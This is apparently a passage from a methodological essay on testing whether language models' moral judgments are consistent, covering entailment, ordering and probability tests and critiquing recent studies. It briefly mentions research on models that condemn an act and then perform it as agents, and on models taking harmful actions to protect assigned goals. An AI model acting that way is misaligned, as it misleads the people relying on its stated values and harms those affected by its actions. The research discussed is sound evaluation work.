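A model may be fairly confident of a principle without being certain of it. Suppose its credence is 0.9 in the principle and 0.9 in the facts. The verdict can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most 0.1 + 0.1. The model's credence in the verdict must therefore be at least 0.8. If *p*, *f* and *v* are the credences in the principle, the facts and the verdict, then

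*v* ≥ *p* + *f* − 1

If two premises each have a probability of 0.9, a conclusion that follows from them must have a probability of at least 0.8, however the premises are related. If the premises are independent, the minimum is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The philosopher Ernest Adams proved the general rule that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties, where uncertainty is 1 minus probability.

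Rearranging the inequality gives the reverse direction:

*p* ≤ 1 + *v* − *f*

A model with a credence of 0.9 that the warning is necessary, but only 0.3 that the doctor may give it, can consistently have a credence of at most 0.4 in the principle. Every case the principle covers sets a limit in this way, and the model's credence in the principle can't exceed the lowest of them. Philosophers rely on this when they argue against a principle with a single counterexample.

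Credences can also show that a violation is less serious than it looks. Suppose a model has credences of 0.7 in the principle, 0.7 in the facts and 0.45 in the verdict. Forced to say yes or no, it answers "yes, yes, no", and at least one of those answers is wrong. But its credences are coherent, because the minimum for the verdict is only 0.4. Each added uncertain premise lowers the minimum. With ten premises at 0.9, the minimum is zero, which is how a large set of individually reasonable beliefs can be inconsistent.

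### Principles with exceptions

The main obstacle to entailment tests is that most moral principles have exceptions. A person who says that breaking a confidence is wrong, and then that a particular doctor may break one to warn a colleague, has probably not contradicted themselves, because they never meant that it was wrong in every case.

W. D. Ross gave the best-known account of such principles in *The Right and the Good* (1930), which lists several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, and not harming others. Each duty counts for or against an act, and when duties conflict, a person has to judge which is weightier in the circumstances. In one of Ross's examples, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend to help the victims of an accident. The promise still counts, since the person owes the friend some amends, but it doesn't settle what to do. Likewise,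 "doctors have a prima facie duty to keep secrets" and "this warning would reveal a secret" together entail that something counts against the warning, but not that the warning is wrong.

Another approach treats moral principles as defaults, like "birds fly". Someone who learns that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, and then withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Strict entailment never works this way, because adding a premise cannot undo a conclusion that already followed. John Horty developed a theory of moral reasons along these lines in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). If a model's principles work as defaults, a verdict that departs from one of them may only mean that the model has identified an exception.

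Jonathan Dancy's particularism goes further than Ross's view that a broken promise always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it. Dancy holds that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, or not count at all. Giving someone pleasure usually counts in an act's favor, but a torturer's pleasure arguably makes the torture worse. In another of Dancy's examples, I borrow a book from you, which normally gives me a reason to return it, and then learn that you stole it from the library. On Dancy's view, I now have no reason at all to give it back to you.

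Critics reply that these examples describe the reasons too loosely. Perhaps the real reason was always that one should return things to their rightful owner, which always counts in favor of returning them. Dancy can answer that nothing guarantees the refinements will ever end. The dispute is about whether anyone can write down a complete principle, not about whether valid arguments are valid. A consistent particularist who rejects a verdict also rejects the principle, and so passes the test. Particularism therefore makes entailment tests uninformative rather than unsound, so long as the principle leaves no room for unstated exceptions.

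### Wordings that keep the test sound

The table compares four ways of stating a duty of confidentiality.

| Wording | Example | Is the test sound? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | A doctor must never reveal a patient's secret, whatever the circumstances | Yes | A sensible model will usually reject the principle, so the test rarely applies |
| A complete list of exceptions | A doctor must not reveal a secret without the patient's consent, a court order or a threat of serious violence, and there are no other exceptions | Yes | The tester must establish that none of the exceptions applies |
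| A reason instead of a verdict | Revealing a secret always counts against an act | Yes, if the conclusion is only that something counts against the act | The test doesn't reach the verdict, and particularists reject the premise |
| A default | Doctors should normally keep secrets | No | A departure from the principle may be a legitimate exception |

Listing exceptions is the most useful of these for verdicts, but the model has to list them before it is given the case. Otherwise it can explain away any clash by adding an exception. The tester asks the model for its exceptions, asks whether the list is complete, and only then writes a case that falls outside it. Suppose the model accepts the list in the table, and the case is about a patient with an inherited disease who refuses to tell a sister who may have it too. The patient hasn't consented to disclosure, and there is no court order or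 threat of violence. If the model answers that the doctor may tell the sister, it has contradicted its own principle.

But the extra conditions weaken the test. The argument now has five premises: the principle, the claim that telling the sister would reveal a secret, and the absence of each of the three exceptions. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in each premise, it needs a credence of only at least 0.5 in the conclusion to be consistent. The tester can restore most of the test's strength by stating the facts in the story, so that the model has no reason to doubt them. An open-ended exception such as "or in similarly serious situations" is harder to handle, because the model can fit almost any case into it.

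### What a clash leaves undecided

The model that would let the doctor tell the sister has made at least one mistake, but the test doesn't show where. Its principle may be too strict, or the sister's sympathetic situation may have skewed its answer in this case.

Moral philosophers face the same choice when a principle clashes with a judgment about a case. John Rawls described a procedure for handling such clashes in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), building on Nelson Goodman's account of how people justify rules of logic. Philosophers repeatedly adjust their views, sometimes changing the principle to fit a firm judgment and sometimes giving up the judgment because the principle is too plausible to abandon. Rawls called the state in which the two fit together reflective equilibrium. Philosophers disagree about which of the two they should usually revise. Peter Singer distrusts intuitions about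 cases, which may come from evolution or upbringing, whereas Ross thought the considered convictions of thoughtful people were the data of ethics.

A tester therefore cannot mark the verdict wrong just because it conflicts with the model's principle. The tester can instead show the model its conflicting answers, ask for a revision, and test the revised principle on new cases in fresh conversations. Fewer conflicts on the new cases would be some evidence that the revision did more than fix the one case the model had seen.

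### Looking for contradictions with modal logic

Some researchers look for contradictions in the model's reasoning rather than in its yes-or-no answers. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on four scenarios. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child says he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts in the language of each of three ethical theories, without naming the theory. Deontology judges acts by duties and rules, utilitarianism by their effects on overall well-being, and virtue ethics by the character they express.

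This gave 36 prompts and 108 answers. Agents built on Gemini worked with human annotators to translate each answer into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers then checked each pair of the three answers for each scenario and theory for contradictions.

The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Over the whole experiment, the conflicts in the paper's tables add up to 19 in 108 pairs, or 18%. Nine of the 36 pairs conflicted for deontology, seven of 36 for utilitarianism and three of 36 for virtue ethics.

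Even the lower figure depends on the prompts being equivalent, and many were not. In the dementia case, one prompt described the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth and ended with the question "Is this morally correct?" The next prompt described telling the truth as putting a rule above a vulnerable person, and ended with the same question. "This" referred to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second. The utilitarian prompts about a library budget differed in their facts. In one, giving money to small rural branches would produce a large gain in utility. In another, dividing the money evenly would reduce total library use, so a good utilitarian might well answer the two prompts differently.

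The translation caused further trouble in the dementia case. Llama said in one answer that the morality of the choice depended on motivations and consequences, and in another that it depended on motivations and the mother's needs. The translators turned "depends on" into "if and only if", and the researchers then treated the two statements as incompatible definitions. But "A if and only if B" and "A if and only if C" can both be true, and people who list different relevant factors on different occasions are hardly contradicting themselves. All three of Llama's conflicts in this case were of that kind.

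GPT-OSS's answers conflicted twice on the same case, both times over what strict or Kantian ethics permits. According to one answer, a strict Kantian would forbid any lie, while according to another, Kantian ethics can allow one when the patient lacks the capacity to understand. This may be confusion about Kant, but all three answers reached the same verdict, in favor of the comforting lie.

The only conflict recorded for the library scenario came from confusing permission with obligation in the utilitarian answers. Llama had called it "morally correct" to fund the smaller branches, which was translated as an obligation. Llama said elsewhere that favoring the busy branches could also be justifiable, so the researchers recorded a contradiction. The two answers are consistent if "morally correct" meant only "permissible".

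The method also seems to have missed a clearer inconsistency. Under the duty prompts, Llama twice favored concentrating library money on the busy branches, but once answered that doing so could amount to systemic discrimination and that an even split was the justifiable solution. The researchers recorded no conflict between those answers. At least one of the conflicts they did record was real, however. In one answer, Llama wrote that funding palliative care for ten dying children, instead of a clinic that would save 50 adults a year, disregarded the value of human life. In another, it defended the same choice as respecting the children's dignity.

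Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may contain unintended cues and that translation can lose nuance. They could have measured the translation problem by having two teams independently translate every answer. The number of "contradictions" between two translations of the same answer would then have served as a noise floor.

### Professed values and actual choices

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024) compared the general values of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with their particular judgments, using two questionnaires from moral psychology. One asks how relevant abstract considerations such as loyalty or fairness are to right and wrong, and the other asks for judgments of concrete misdeeds. The models were reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but their abstract values did not match their concrete judgments, which the paper calls hypocrisy.

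The study correlated the two sets of scores, which is a much looser test than entailment. A model can rate loyalty as very important and still not rate a particular disloyal act as very bad. The models' answers also barely varied from run to run. Correlations depend on variation, so nearly constant answers can produce a weak correlation even if the model is perfectly consistent.

More recent models show the same gap between values and choices. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models filled in a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. They also answered questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. The correlation between the values a model professed and the values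 expressed by its choices averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests.

These results are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they look. The ten models' choices correlated almost perfectly with one another (0.99 to 1.00), and the models' average correlated just as closely with the human average (0.99). This suggests that some actions were better advice than others, whatever the adviser's values. Someone who cares little for tradition may still recommend the traditional option when it is the most sensible of the four. Four of the models could usually identify which value an action expressed, picking the action that matched a named value 88.7% of the time.

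Gu and colleagues came closer to testing general principles against particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions, asked each in ten paraphrases, and compared the answers with the model's choices in concrete situations. They measured the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between how often a model endorses a principle in general and how often its choices fit that principle. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For moral dilemmas alone, it was 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

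But the principles often did not entail the choices. In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then made a driverless car swerve to hit one person instead of five, but not to hit two people instead of five. The researchers counted the second choice as a departure from the principle. But accepting one death to save five doesn't commit anyone to accepting two. Even the first choice didn't strictly follow, because an act can be acceptable without being what the car *should* do. In a sound version of the test, the researchers would ask whether one must always choose the option with the fewest deaths, whatever the other circumstances, and GPT-4.1 might well have said no to that.

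Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions, although the prompts required a choice, so the researchers had to leave it out of the comparison. It still chose between options in the concrete situations. A model that takes no position on general principles can't fail an entailment test, but such caution may also be right if most of the general statements were too crude to accept.

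### Supplying the principle

A tester can avoid this problem by putting the principle in the prompt. This tests whether the model can apply a principle to a case, but no longer tests whether it is faithful to its own views. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) used this approach to test 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas written by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, each involving a conflict between two values.

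The researchers first recorded the models' own choices, using two question forms, each with the options in both orders. The most consistent model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the same action in all four versions of 82.7% of the dilemmas. On dilemmas with unanimous answers, and with the least consistent models excluded, models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time, the long term over the short term 84% of the time, and the community over the individual 72% of the time. The researchers also report a 68% preference between justice and mercy, but they name mercy as the preferred value in the results section and justice in the summary.

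Then the prompt stated that the value the model had not chosen was more important. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its choice in 83.1% of dilemmas and GPT-4o in 71.0%. When the prompt gave only examples of choices that favored the other value, no model switched more than 44.1% of the time.

The remaining 17% and 29% are not necessarily violations. "Truth is more important than loyalty" can mean that truth always takes priority, or that it usually weighs more, and on the second reading a great betrayal can still outweigh a small lie. The facts are also open to dispute. In one dilemma, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife. Urging him to confess is labeled as truth, and keeping the secret is labeled as loyalty. But urging him to confess instead of exposing him is arguably loyal too. A model that classified it that way could follow the principle and still disagree with the label,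 so the full test includes separate questions about the facts.

Yuan and colleagues also added good and bad consequences to the options. GPT-4o changed its choice in 5.6% of dilemmas when the consequences counted against it, while Qwen2-7B did so in 31.9%. The researchers interpreted the steadier models as leaning towards deontology. But a changed choice isn't an inconsistency here, because the consequences are new facts that someone who weighs duties as Ross did should consider.

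### From reasons and verdicts to actions

Models also state principles when they justify a choice, and the justification may have little to do with the choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted models' explanations by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. In six dilemmas, all the explanations fell into the two highest stages. The choices depended mostly on the dilemma. Nearly all the models broke the rule in cases about a trolley, stolen food and a promise, and nearly all followed it in a case about a doctor. The stage of the explanation did not determine the choice, a pattern the paper calls moral decoupling. But Kohlberg's stages classify how people reason, not what they conclude, so an appeal to universal principles can support either keeping a rule or breaking it. To find a contradiction, a tester would have to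 take the specific principle stated in one explanation and apply it to another case.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) follows a longer chain of questions in health care, from whether patients are responsible for their behavior, to what caused their disease, to who should receive treatment. Asking about each step can help locate where a model's answers become inconsistent. But the last step requires a separate moral premise, that responsibility should affect treatment. A model could answer without contradiction that a smoker is responsible for a lung disease and that responsibility should have no effect on treatment.

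The final gap is between what a model judges to be right and what it does. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asks a model, as an observer, what would be right in a scenario, then makes it the agent in a matching scenario and records its actions. A model can condemn an act and then perform it without making inconsistent claims. The mismatch becomes a violation only if the model also makes a claim about its own conduct, such as "I would not do this", which the recorded action can then show to be false.

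## Ordering tests: monotonicity and transitivity

An entailment test works only if the model accepts a general principle. An ordering test requires less, because the tester only has to know the direction of a factor's effect, not its size. For example, people can disagree about how likely an attack must be before a doctor may reveal a patient's secret, and still agree that a more likely attack doesn't weaken the case for revealing it.

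The relation in this example is monotonicity. If a relevant quantity rises and everything else stays fixed, the correct judgment may move only one way. Let s and s′ be two levels of the quantity, and V(s) the correct judgment at level s, on a scale where higher means more in favor:

s ≤ s′ ⇒ V(s) ≤ V(s′)

Transitivity is a relation between comparisons. If A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

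To test monotonicity, the tester writes a series of questions that raise the quantity step by step, and asks each one in a separate conversation. To test transitivity, the tester asks the model to compare every pair from three or more options. Ratings can't replace these comparisons, because numbers always fall into an order. A model that rates A at 7, B at 5 and C at 3 has ranked them, even if it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A when comparing them in pairs.

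### Scoring ladders and circles

The simplest score for a ladder is the share of adjacent reversals, meaning neighboring steps where the answer moves the wrong way. Fluri and colleagues instead used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the answers with the order they should have:

violation = (1 − ρ) / 2

The score is 0 for a perfect order, 1 for a complete reversal, and 0.5 on average for random answers. When no answers tie, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of answers and d is the gap between an answer's actual rank and its correct rank.

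Suppose a model forecasts the total number of people, in thousands, who will have climbed Mount Everest by each of five successive dates. This total can't fall from one date to the next.

| Forecasts, in thousands | Adjacent reversals | ρ | (1 − ρ) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, 10, 9, 11, 12 | 1 of 4 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12, 8 | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 | 4 of 4 | −1 | 1 |

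The middle two rows have the same number of reversals, but their rank correlations differ because one row is only slightly out of order, while in the other the last forecast is lower than all the rest. Both scores ignore how far a forecast falls, so a drop of one climber can count as much as a drop of a thousand.

For transitivity, the usual score is the share of triples that form a circle. Three comparisons can have eight patterns of answers, two of which are circles, so random answers produce circles 25% of the time. If the model has compared every pair of n options without ties, the number of circles is

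n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6 − Σ w(w − 1) / 2

where w is the number of comparisons that an option wins and the sum runs over all the options. The first term counts all the triples, and the second counts those in which one option beats both of the others. Any longer circle contains a circle of three, so a count of zero means that the comparisons fit a single ranking.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 questions about quantities that can only rise or only fall over time, such as sports records and the total number of new medicines approved in the United States. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the value in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, and took the median of several answers for each year. They counted a violation as strong if it scored above 0.2. This threshold excludes small errors such as two separate swaps of neighboring forecasts, which would score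 only 0.1 if no forecasts tied. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42.0% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.0%.

The relation almost always holds for these questions. Whatever happens, everyone who had climbed Everest by 2025 will be among those who have climbed it by 2028. Sports records are slightly less reliable because officials can annul them. After athletics officials annulled Ben Johnson's time of 9.83 seconds in the men's 100 meters, the record rose to 9.92.

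The same researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo's bail decisions with data on 1,560 suspects. The news organization ProPublica had collected the data to investigate bias in a program that predicts reoffending. The researchers made ten altered versions of each record by changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanor and a felony. The model refused bail to 78 suspects (5%) on their real records but granted it when their records were made worse.

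The 5% probably understates the problem, because only suspects the model first refused could produce this violation. Fluri and colleagues think the model was fairly consistent here because each case had so few features that a simple rule could decide it. Moral dilemmas written in ordinary prose usually have more features.

More recent models had trouble with a similar task. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ladders of evidence with four levels. The probability of an outcome should have moved steadily in one direction from level to level, but in English, between 27.8% and 33.3% of the steps went the wrong way. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that training improves one-step reasoning about probability more than consistent updating over several steps.

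But two models from different companies both reversed exactly a third of the steps, which suggests a possible flaw in the ladders. A ladder with four levels has three steps, so if one step on each ladder pointed the wrong way, every sensible model would have a reversal rate of 33.3%. Human raters who ordered the levels without knowing the intended answer could show whether the ladders or the models are at fault.

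### Raising the stakes for the doctor

In the doctor's case, a tester can raise both the chance that the patient will attack the former colleague and the severity of the injury. With four levels of each, there are 16 questions about whether the doctor may give a warning. The table shows one consistent set of verdicts.

| Threatened injury | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
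| A bruise | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A broken arm | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| Loss of sight | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Death | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

The verdict must never change from "permissible" to "wrong" as one moves right or down. The tester can check this without knowing where the boundary should be.

Using two quantities makes the test much harder to pass by luck. On a single ladder with four levels, 5 of the 16 possible patterns are consistent, so a model that answers at random passes 31% of the time. On the full grid, only 70 of the 65,536 possible patterns are consistent, or about 0.1%.

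Keeping everything else fixed is difficult in a story. A threat to kill may sound like an empty boast while a threat to break an arm sounds real, so a model could reasonably infer that the more severe attack is less likely. The tester should therefore state the same probability of attack as a fact in every version. The doctor's other options should also stay the same. If the police appear only in the murder version, calling them may be better than warning the colleague, and the model could rightly change its verdict on the warning.

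Some ordered sets of cases can't be used to test monotonicity because there is no agreement on which way the answer should change. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes wrongdoing at four levels of severity, from minor to critical, and varies how close the observer is to the wrongdoer, from stranger to family member. The severity levels could support a monotonicity test of whether the observer may report the wrongdoing, but the closeness levels could not. Loyalty may count against reporting a brother, yet a family member may also have a special responsibility to stop him.

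### Factors that interact, and numbers that may not count

Moral philosophers often compare two cases that differ in one factor, find that the factor matters there, and conclude that it matters everywhere. In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan criticized this reasoning for assuming that each factor adds the same amount to an act's moral status whatever other factors are present. One of his counterexamples is self-defense. Killing someone is usually worse than letting them die, but the two may be equally permissible when the person is a murderous attacker.

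Monotonicity doesn't depend on this assumption. A factor can matter more in some cases than in others, or not at all. Suppose the case for a warning depends on expected harm, which is the chance of the attack multiplied by its severity. Raising the chance then matters a great deal if the injury is death and very little if it is a bruise. The factors don't simply add up, but a higher chance still never weakens the case. Kagan's argument does rule out a stricter test, in which the same rise in probability must change a model's ratings by the same amount at every level of severity. Only a factor that reverses direction, as Dancy thinks pleasure does when a torturer feels it, would violate monotonicity.

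The tester could also raise the number of people whom the patient threatens. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek denies that a larger number strengthens the case for helping a group. He imagines a supply of medicine that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin, because no single person suffers the sum of the five people's losses. A model with this view gives the same verdict however large the group is. It passes if the test requires only that the case for helping the group never weakens as the group grows, but fails if the case must get stronger.

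Taurek's view causes more trouble for transitivity. Suppose a rescuer compares, two at a time, saving Ann, Ben, or both Ben and Cleo. Someone who follows Taurek tosses a coin between Ann and Ben, and another between Ann and the pair, but surely saves Ben and Cleo rather than Ben alone. In a quarter of trials, the coins will favor Ann over the pair and Ben over Ann, which makes a circle with the choice of the pair over Ben. Random answers also produce circles a quarter of the time, so the tester can't use the score to distinguish a model that follows Taurek from one that has no view. The tester should offer the answer "neither is better" and count a circle only when the model prefers one option in all three comparisons.

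### Whether "worse than" can go round in a circle

In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Larry Temkin argues that even strict comparisons can form a circle, using an argument that Stuart Rachels also helped to create. A slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long seems worse than two years of torture. A still milder pain that lasts several times longer again seems worse than that. After enough steps, the pain is only an occasional mosquito bite over an enormously long life. By transitivity, those bites are worse than two years of torture, yet almost everyone thinks the torture is worse.

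Temkin's explanation is that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration matters most when comparing two pains of similar intensity, but intensity matters most when comparing torture with a mosquito bite. If the relevant considerations depend on the pair of options, the results of the comparisons may not fit a single ranking.

John Broome replies in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that transitivity is part of the meaning of comparatives such as "worse than" and "taller than". If so, one of the judgments about pain must be mistaken. Perhaps at some step a longer, milder pain isn't worse, or perhaps enough mosquito bites are worse than torture. Others defend transitivity with a "money pump". Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and end up with the original option and less money. This argument shows that people with circular preferences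 can lose money, but it doesn't show that the moral judgments behind those preferences are false.

A tester can avoid the dispute by using options that differ in only one respect. Temkin's circle depends on a trade-off between intensity and duration, so it doesn't arise if every option is the same pain for a different number of days. The table sorts some possible changes by how widely people would accept the resulting ordering.

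| Change to the case | Do almost all moral views accept the ordering? |
|---|---|
| The same injury to the same innocent person becomes more likely | Yes |
| The same person suffers a second injury as well as the first | Yes |
| The same pain lasts longer | Yes |
| More people face the same injury, including everyone who faced it before | Yes, if the test allows the verdict to stay the same |
| The injury becomes milder but affects more people or lasts longer | No, because views differ on how to trade severity against numbers and time |
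| Someone gets more pleasure | No, because the pleasure may be undeserved or cruel |

These tests assume that the act prevents the harm and has no other effects. The safest changes also make the easiest questions, so a model may pass every test that uses them and still be inconsistent about the trade-offs that make moral problems hard.

### How often models go round in circles

Large models rarely produce circles when the options are very different. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a circle, and smaller models produced circles more often. Options that are closer together are harder to rank. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models compared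 long answers to the same question, and the rate of circles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

A single scale can describe a model's judgments of harm almost perfectly. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct which of two harmful acts was more severe, and averaged the answers over several versions of the prompt. They then gave each harm a severity v, so that the model's probability of judging harm j more severe than harm k was as close as possible to

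σ(vⱼ − vₖ)

where σ is again the S-shaped logistic function. The order of the fitted severities matched the model's judgment on 98% of the pairs, and the exceptions were among the harms that the model found hardest to tell apart. Each circle needs at least one comparison that goes against the scale. With three comparisons in a triple and 2% of all pairs going against the scale, at most about 6% of the triples can be circles.

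However, averaging over prompts may make a model look more orderly than it is. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested this with seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. Five models judged which wrong was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs, at six levels of severity and with the two wrongs in both orders. Of the resulting 60 sets of comparisons, 36 fitted a single ranking, whereas random choices would do so only about once in 400 times. But only 8 sets showed a probability of at least 90% for the higher-ranked wrong in every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

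Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the model's ranking or its circular preferences in 26 of 30 cases. In one set of Grok's choices, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least bad. When the researchers averaged all the sets, four of the five models had a ranking without cycles, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match any individual set of that model's choices.

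A model that always picks the first option can pass a transitivity test. If the tester presents each pair in alphabetical order, the model picks A over B, B over C and A over C, which is a transitive ranking. Reversing every pair produces the opposite ranking, which is also transitive, so the tester can detect the bias only by comparing the two rankings.

### One ranking or several

Circles can also appear when a model switches between several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same paradox in voting in the eighteenth century.

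In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models for intransitive preferences. One task used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which a runaway car must hit one of two people or groups. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, a single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item could not explain the answers. Keeping the prompt and the order of the options constant did not remove the problem.

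A mixture of rankings often predicted the answers better than a single ranking. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Chawla and colleagues suggest that these rankings may reflect the different values of the people who wrote the training text. But the number was also almost five for OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of US city populations, which have only one correct order, so multiple rankings can also be a sign of ignorance.

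*Do large language models rank moral values?* gives another reason for doubt. If A ranks above B in 90% of the rankings that a model draws on, and B ranks above C in 90%, then A must rank above C in at least 80%. The arithmetic is the same as for uncertain premises. Only 13 of the 60 sets met this condition and the others required for a mixture of rankings. After averaging, the choices of four of the five models met them all. A mixture may therefore describe a model's pooled answers better than its answers to any one form of a question.

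Even if a model does draw on several rankings, each consistent on its own, the model as a whole is inconsistent, because a user who asks twice may get answers that can't both be right.

Models may be more consistent when they reason before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested four principles of rational choice, including transitivity, and found that models followed them more often with reasoning turned on. The models in the study of seven wrongs answered without reasoning, so its results may understate how consistent the same models can be.

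### Choices from a budget

Pairwise comparisons use only two options at a time. Economists have a more general test for choices from larger sets, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Suppose a model has $12 million to spend on clinics and wells in a poor region, and the prices change between two rounds.

| Round | Price of a clinic | Price of a well | Model's choice | Cost of the other round's choice |
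|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $2 million | 2 clinics, 5 wells | $9 million |
| 2 | $2 million | $1 million | 5 clinics, 2 wells | $9 million |

In round 1, the model could have bought 5 clinics and 2 wells with $3 million to spare. It chose 2 clinics and 5 wells, so it apparently prefers that combination. In round 2, it could have bought 2 clinics and 5 wells with $3 million to spare, but it chose 5 clinics and 2 wells. Assuming that more clinics and wells are always better, no stable set of priorities can explain both choices.

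GARP forbids this pattern, even across a longer chain of choices. If a chain shows that the model finds one bundle at least as good as another, the model must not choose the second bundle when the first costs less than the budget. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP if and only if a utility function can score the bundles so that each chosen bundle has the highest score the budget allows. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that a model that satisfies GARP therefore passes every other possible test of utility maximization on the same data, though its utility function may still be a terrible one.

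Afriat also proposed a score for how close the choices come to being consistent. The tester multiplies the budget by a factor e (at most 1) when working out which bundles the model could have afforded, and the score is the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. In the example, each rejected bundle cost $9 million out of $12 million, so the score is 0.75. A score of 1 usually means there is no contradiction, but Andrews notes that a contradiction can also score 1 if a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget.

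In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) adapted the method to moral questions. The survey had five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and a model could rate its agreement with each from 0 to 5. After one unconstrained round, each of 39 models faced 160 rounds in which it had to choose one of 100 ready-made sets of five ratings. Every set in a round used the same budget of 12 points, and changing the rating of one statement used twice as many points as changing any other. Some budgets used points for raising a rating and others for lowering it, because a higher rating is not always better.

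The 100 sets were chosen at random, so a consistent model's favorite could be missing. Seror therefore compared each model's score with the scores of 1,000 simulated sets of random choices. Seven of the 39 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored in the top 5% relative to the simulations, compared with about two expected by chance. This is some evidence that a few of these 2024 models have stable preferences. However, the seven models' scores were low, with a minimum of 0.333. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5 averaged over 0.997 on budgeting problems about matters such as food and risk, though these involved only two goods at a time.

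The seven models' preferences may not have been moral ones either. Seror's estimates of each model's ideal ratings lay between 2.2 and 3.06 on all five statements, close to the middle of the scale. A model that tended to choose numbers near the middle, whatever the statement said, would show the same pattern. One of the seven, Llama 3.2 1B, rated every statement 0 when it could choose freely, but its estimated ideals were all between 2.2 and 2.8. To rule out a general tendency toward middle numbers, a tester could reword some of the statements as their opposites or replace them with meaningless ones, and see whether the estimated ideals changed.

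## Probability tests: whether stated credences fit together

An ordering test checks only whether a model's answers move in the right direction. A probability test also checks their size, because the rules of probability often fix what one credence must be once others are given. Three rules cover ordinary credences:

- No credence is below 0 or above 1.
- A claim that is certain to be true has a credence of 1.
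- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences.

The rule for negations follows from these, because a claim and its negation cannot both be true and one of them must be. One more rule covers conditional credences. The credence in Q given P, multiplied by the credence in P, must equal the credence that both are true. Philosophers call a set of credences coherent if it satisfies all these rules.

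### Dutch books

A model whose credences are incoherent can lose money by betting on them. Suppose a credence of 0.7 in rain makes 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. A model that gives Oslo a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of a dry day should then be willing to pay 70 cents for a rain ticket and 50 cents for a dry-day ticket. Anyone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, so the model loses 20 cents whatever the weather. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by someone's own stated probabilities but together guarantee that person a loss.

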